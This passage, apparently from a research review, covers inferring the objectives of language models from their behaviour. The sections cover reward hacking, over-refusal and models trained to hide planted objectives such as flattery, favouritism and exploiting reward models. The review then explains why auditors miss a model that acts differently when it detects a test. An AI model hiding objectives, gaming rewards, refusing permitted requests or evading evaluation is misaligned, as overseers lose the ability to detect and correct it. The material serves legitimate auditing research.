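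The researchers also added threats of penalties for inequality or promises of rewards for equality. Each raised fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models, and efficiency fell. This is weaker evidence of instability, because a prompt that penalises inequality changes the task, and a scheduler with the stable aim of following its instructions would respond the same way.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with people as allocators who received no share themselves. The models mostly chose efficient allocations, even when these gave recipients very unequal payoffs. They often chose envy-free allocations, where nobody prefers another person's share, but rarely equalised payoffs.

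*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) puts the models in the position of a recipient instead. Four people divide ten items, and the model judges its own share. Some questions asked whether the share was acceptable, and others asked whether the model wanted to swap with somebody. Declining to swap counted as judging the share fair. Seven models answered the same 1,500 questions as 150 human participants and agreed with them 55% to 67% of the time.

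| | Judged fair when asked if acceptable | Judged fair when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

The written reasoning of three models suggests why the question they were asked mattered. When the models could see everyone's items and were offered a swap, they mostly reasoned about their own gain, unless the allocation was already envy-free. When asked whether their share was acceptable, they more often checked whether it was proportional or whether they would envy anyone. Changing the story from pirates to siblings or refugees had little systematic effect. Han and colleagues conclude that a model's criterion depends on what it has to decide, though written reasoning may not show what determined an answer.

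### Other prompts and newer versions

Stability varies a lot from model to model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, from June 2026, tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term benefits, presenting the same choice in eight settings. The share of long-term choices moved by more than 20 percentage points for some models and barely changed for others.

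*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) found that the choice of model affected the answers more than the wording of the prompt did. Each of the nine open-weight models tested gave stable answers about flights, restaurants and products, but the models disagreed with one another even about the most likely choice. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about the model that replaces it.

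Newer models may be more consistent. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that as models improved, their choices about risk became much more stable and came closer to maximising the expected result. The remaining instability seemed to come from scenarios that kept the model from committing to a single principle. A scheduler told to balance fairness against throughput, with no weights given, is likely to have the same problem.

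Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reviews revealed-preference tests of language models and warns that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Rawat recommends using these tests to diagnose a particular system, not as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function.

### No objective, or one for each context?

These results may mean that there is no objective to find. The model would then be producing a plausible answer to each prompt, and the auditor's penalties would only summarise the prompts in the sample. The effects of irrelevant options and list positions support this reading, since no sensible objective would depend on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also supports it, finding that models didn't do better work on other tasks when offered outcomes they had consistently preferred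 in earlier choices.

The other reading is that the objective depends on the context. For example, suppose the auditor describes the two days that violated GARP by counting long and short jobs instead of A's and B's jobs. Both days then have the same prices and the same plan, five long jobs and two short ones, so they no longer violate GARP. A scheduler that starts the longest jobs first would produce these plans, which fit a simple objective over job lengths but no consistent objective over customers.

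An auditor who allows a different objective for every prompt can explain any behavior, so this reading needs limits. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about irrational planners raises the same difficulty. The auditor should name the contexts in advance, estimate weights for each context from some of the cases, and test whether those weights predict the remaining cases better than a single set does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to three games. It describes outcomes in every game in terms of money, equality and environmental effects, but estimates the weights separately for each game and models decision errors alongside them.

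The evidence fits the second reading better where the context changes what the model has to decide, as in the fairness questions. The first reading is more plausible for near-ties, where the order of the options can determine the choice. A single scheduler could show both patterns.

If the scheduler has no stable objective, the auditor shouldn't report penalties or use them to predict plans for new kinds of day. The auditor can still test the declared objective by drawing cases at random from actual use and reporting how often the scheduler falls short, by how much, and which customers lose out. The operator could also let a solver with written weights make the final allocation.

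If the objective depends on the context, the auditor can report a range of penalties for each context. The contexts should cover the prompts, length limits and list orders that the operator uses, and a new model version needs a new audit. Pooling plans from different contexts can be misleading. Suppose the cluster's scheduler is a language model, and the operator used a different prompt on the ten atypical days in the 90/10 log. Fitting all 100 days together would still put A's share at the tie of 2/3, which may not describe the scheduler under either prompt. To fit each prompt separately, the auditor needs a log that records the prompt and model version behind every plan.

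## Can inference from behaviour find the objectives of language models, including hidden ones?

Even if a language model's plans reveal no stable objective, its developers usually trained it with an explicit one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model, a network that scores text in line with people's judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Researchers who run this training themselves know the reward, so they can compare it with the reward they infer from the model's replies, a check that studies of human planners lacked.

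If training reaches its optimum, the trained model π_E and the original model π₀ satisfy

π_E(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/λ),

where x is a prompt, y a reply, R the reward and λ the weight of the penalty for moving away. This is an entropy-regularised planner that starts from π₀ instead of from even odds. Taking logarithms gives

R(x,y) = λ log(π_E(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt.

If training tripled the probability of one reply and halved that of another reply to the same prompt, the reward for the first is higher by λ ln 6, or about 1.8λ. Researchers cannot compare rewards across prompts because each prompt has its own unknown constant, which is the usual ambiguity of one free number per state. They also cannot sample every possible reply, so they further assume that the reward depends on a limited set of features of the text.

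### Recovering a reward that the researchers know

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt, using two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then searched for a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin, with a heavier penalty for wrong orderings. The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% of labelled test sentences for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

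Many different rewards did about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues saved one after each of 60 passes through the data and examined eight that classified well. Some gave large bonuses to harmless text, while others gave large penalties to toxic text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can pick the reward that suits the task. But an auditor has to find the reward the model was actually trained on.

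*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates a distribution over possible rewards. For each prompt, the researchers collect one reply from the trained model and one from the original model, and treat the trained model's reply as preferred. They then apply Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with the Boltzmann rule, taking the reward to be a weighted sum of text features. They split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior (the updated distribution of weights) from each round as the prior for the next.

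For a model with a billion parameters, five rounds of this procedure narrowed the set of plausible weights more than one round did. The log-determinant of the weights' covariance, which falls as the set shrinks, was −196 after one round and −897 after five. Accuracy at picking out the trained model's reply hardly changed, from 76.0% to 75.2%. On a second task, where the true reward scored helpfulness, accuracy was about 73%.

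The extra rounds mattered more when the researchers used the inferred rewards to retrain the original model. Training on the first round's reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words because they contain hardly any words. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Retraining is a harder test than prediction because it pushes the model toward whatever text the inferred reward overrates.

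The shrinking spread is weaker evidence because, as with the 90/10 log, a posterior can narrow around a wrong answer if the noise model is wrong. Bou and colleagues also treat the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others, which can make the range look too narrow. If two features always appear together, the data determine only the sum of their weights, so one weight could rise while the other falls. An approximation with independent weights would still give both a narrow range, and the next round would start from those ranges.

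Their method also flags prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the posterior became less certain about the replies. Its variance separated prompts with the keywords from those without, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier applied to the outputs scored below 0.6. Across replies, the variance had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data, partly because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features. An auditor can still use the variance to find where the inferred reward is unreliable, but not to learn what the model is optimising there.

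In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) require a larger margin on the pairs that an inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They used 20,000 pairs from each family of small models, and they prove that the larger margin shrinks the set of compatible rewards. However, the extra precision comes from the margin. On Day 1 at the cluster, the plan (0, 4) implies only that A's share is at least 0.5. If the auditor also required (0, 4) to beat (4, 0) by a full point, A's share would have to be at least 0.625, and equal penalties would seem inconsistent with the log.

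Retraining a model with the new rewards reduced the rate of toxic replies to about 6%, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward. But, as in the café example, an objective can predict well and still be wrong. The version of the method that found the difficult pairs without toxicity labels classified best, with an AUC of 0.92. Its distance from the true reward, after removing differences of scale and level, was 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the corresponding standard method and 0.63 for the version with labels. Patel and colleagues describe the label-free version as the most faithful, but in their own results it is the farthest of the three from the true reward.

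### Looking inside the reconstructed reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the log-ratio equation directly in *IR³*. For each prompt, they mix one reply from the trained model with four from the original model, and train a network to pick out the trained model's reply. The unknown constant is the same for all five replies, so it cancels. The score the network learns to give each reply is the reconstructed reward.

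They tested this on a model with seven billion parameters and five known reward models. The rank correlation between the true and reconstructed rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. When they trained a new model on the reconstructed reward, a judge preferred its replies to those of the original RLHF model 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

The next step is to find out what the reconstructed reward depends on. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another network's internal numbers as a few active features at a time, which people can then try to interpret. Beigi and colleagues apply one just before the reward network's final layer. Because that layer only adds up its inputs, each feature's contribution to the reward can be calculated separately. They then look for features that contribute unusually much in examples of reward hacking,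 where a reply earns a high reward without being good.

They found 22 such features for a model biased toward long answers, in four groups: wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. They found 19 for a model that refused too many requests. The combined contribution of these features identified hacked replies with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the reward score and simple rules such as length. Penalising the features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

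The autoencoder analyses the reconstructed reward, not the language model. Since Beigi and colleagues built that reward entirely from sampled replies, it can't contain an objective that never affected those replies.

### How much the auditors already knew

Beigi and colleagues say their method found the groups of features without being told what to look for. But they acknowledge that it needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, and labelling those examples requires some idea of what the hacking looks like. The other studies also depended on prior knowledge.

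In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) could study commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI because they didn't need an original model for comparison. They asked the models what a speaker would say about, for example, a cake the speaker privately rates one star out of five. From the models' choices among eight phrases, they inferred weights on three goals: giving information, being kind, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. Versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on kindness. The inferred weights predicted new answers with about half the error of random weights. If a model had a fourth goal, it could have appeared only as a distortion in the weights on these three.

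| Study | What the researchers supplied in advance |
|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Text divided into toxic and non-toxic |
| Bou and colleagues | The original model and prompts chosen to test toxicity or helpfulness |
| Patel and colleagues | The original model, prompts likely to draw toxic replies and, in some versions, toxicity labels |
| Beigi and colleagues | The original model and labelled examples of each kind of hacking |
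| Murthy and colleagues | Three named goals |

Some studies use general text features, which represent much of what a sentence contains, unlike a scheduler's short list of terms. A reward fitted to these features could therefore pick up a preference that nobody had named, if the prompts bring it out. The length bias in Beigi and colleagues' work is the closest example. But prompts about toxicity are unlikely to reveal, say, a preference for one company's products. Comparing two models also cancels whatever they share, so the inferred reward would omit an objective that the original model already had.

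### Models trained to conceal an objective

Researchers have to plant an objective to test whether auditors can find one they don't already suspect. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, one group trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Other teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the organisers also analysed eight auditing techniques.

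This objective is hard to find because its effects look unrelated. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied a public reconstruction of the model with 52 behaviours, each meant to exploit a supposed bias of reward models. They used other models with known behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. With the add-on, the reconstructed model described 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. It never stated their common purpose, which was to score well with reward models.

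An auditor with those 16 descriptions could attribute the behaviours to one objective or to 16 unrelated quirks. Both explanations fit the behaviours found so far, but they predict different responses to a new bias. The auditor could test them by telling the model about another bias of reward models and checking whether its replies change to exploit it. However, the auditor would already have to suspect the common purpose to design that test.

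AuditBench replaces the human teams with an automated investigator, so researchers can repeat the game and compare tools. It contains 56 models built on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

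The investigator is a language-model agent that can chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right.

| Extra tool | What it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Many varied text fragments for the target to continue | Input without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the target to write the user's side of a conversation | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
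| Many varied opening words that the target's reply must start with | Control of the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Results of a standard set of test conversations | Ordinary chat | 30.9% |
| Pushing internal activations toward honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote the varied inputs. When the investigator had to write them itself, the same three techniques gave no improvement over ordinary chat. The investigator often failed to use the tools it had, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, it never tried that tool.

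These indirect techniques can work because the target may reveal the condition that triggers a behaviour, as it did with positive feedback for Anthropic researchers. The default investigator rarely found this behaviour, since it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the target had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked there. The investigator then tried users from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

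Text continuation probably worked partly because of how the researchers made the models. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the continuations may have repeated what was in those documents. An objective that arose by accident might not be described in any training documents. On models that learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stricter training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

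Tools that read or change a model's internals gave mixed results. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stricter training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The tools did help in particular cases. For example, on one model from a group that criticised proposals to regulate AI, the default investigator noticed this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder that showed features related to AI governance, it noticed the behaviour in 8. But two of the techniques based on varied inputs succeeded in 15 runs without access to internals.

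None of the tools gave the investigator the target's training data, which success had depended on in earlier automated versions of the auditing game. Where an auditor can get this data, it may be the most direct evidence, because the auditor can read the conversations that reward a behaviour even if the model never shows that behaviour in a test.

These success rates may not predict how well a real audit would work. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a normal model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained for sabotage and flagged neither of two benign ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal anything. Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find.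 *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against a control model, Qwen3-14B, and only 7 clearly showed their intended behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also points out that it is unclear whether tools that find implanted behaviours would find naturally occurring ones.

### Objectives that agree on every test

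Suppose the cluster's scheduler gives each unmet job a penalty of 1, but adds an extra penalty k for A's jobs when the queue contains a certain project code. Let z be 1 on days with the code and 0 on all other days. The penalties are then

c_A = 1 + kz and c_B = 1.

If z is 0 on every day in the log, k has no effect on any of the plans, so its compatible set contains every value, however long and accurate the log is.

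Random tests find such a condition only if they happen to include it. If it holds in one case in 10,000, an auditor who runs 1,000 random cases has a 90% chance of missing it. The auditor would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of including it even once, and would still have to notice that one plan was different. Methods that choose informative tests don't solve this, because somebody must first list the condition as a possibility.

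A planner that behaves differently when tested is a special case in which z is 0 during tests and 1 in ordinary use. More tests can't help, because z is 0 in all of them unless the planner misclassifies a test as ordinary use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that if a model can distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, its behaviour in the evaluation is not enough to identify its objective, however thorough the evaluation is.

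Some language models register when they are being tested. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that a method for reading Claude's internal activations found signs of this on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real traffic. A model that registers a test has the information it would need to act differently during one, though this doesn't show that it does.

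Records of ordinary use can help, because they include cases where z is 1. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) recommends, in general terms, that evaluators make finer distinctions between cases or add a source of information that the system doesn't control. At the cluster, that source might be customers' own records of which jobs failed to run. But if the condition has never occurred in ordinary use, no record of behaviour contains any trace of it.

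### What access to internals adds

If two models would respond differently to even one input, their weights or the software around them must differ, even if both have given the same answer in every test so far. An auditor with the weights therefore has information that could distinguish the models, but has to find it among billions of numbers.

One way to interpret a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent its state at each point in a text, is to translate them into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model. One copy describes an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so the researchers don't have to list in advance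 what the descriptions might mention.

They gave this tool to agents investigating the model from Anthropic's auditing game. These agents found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the model's training data. The tool also helped explain an accidental fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

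The descriptions sometimes include details that were never in the text, so an auditor should treat them as hypotheses. The general theme is usually right, and themes that recur at neighbouring points are more reliable.

Changing a model's internals and seeing what happens is a stronger test than only observing them. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on two models with planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand. The researchers located internal features that were more active when the objective showed in the output, and suppressed them. The planted behaviour fell from 100% of the relevant replies to none. This is evidence that the features help to produce the behaviour, which correlation alone couldn't establish. But the researchers already knew each objective and had examples of it.

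If the auditor has a trusted earlier version, comparing its weights with the current model's can narrow the search. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that fine-tuning changes the weights mainly along a few directions, and keeps only the dominant one to isolate the implanted behaviour. Like comparing replies in inverse reinforcement learning, comparing weights can't reveal what the trusted version already contained.

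Researchers still disagree about how much these tools help in practice. On an earlier version of AuditBench, the add-on from Shenoy and colleagues, which needs the target model's weights, had a 59% success rate, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. On the revised version, the best tool that doesn't use the model's internals reaches 58.0%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, concludes that current tools such as activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, give auditing agents no clear gains. Some methods look for a conflict between a model's stated and actual objectives. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that these methods will miss a model whose stated and actual objectives match but are wrong.

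None of these tools returns a ratio of penalties. Their main use for inverse optimization would be to suggest terms the auditor had not thought to list. Suppose the scheduler is a language model, and the project code keeps appearing in descriptions of its activations. The auditor can then run Day 2 with and without the code in the queue. If the plan changes from (2, 0) to (0, 4) when the code is present, an unmet A job must count at least twice as much as an unmet B job on such days, so k is at least 1. The auditor should submit both cases as ordinary work, in case the scheduler treats an obvious test differently.
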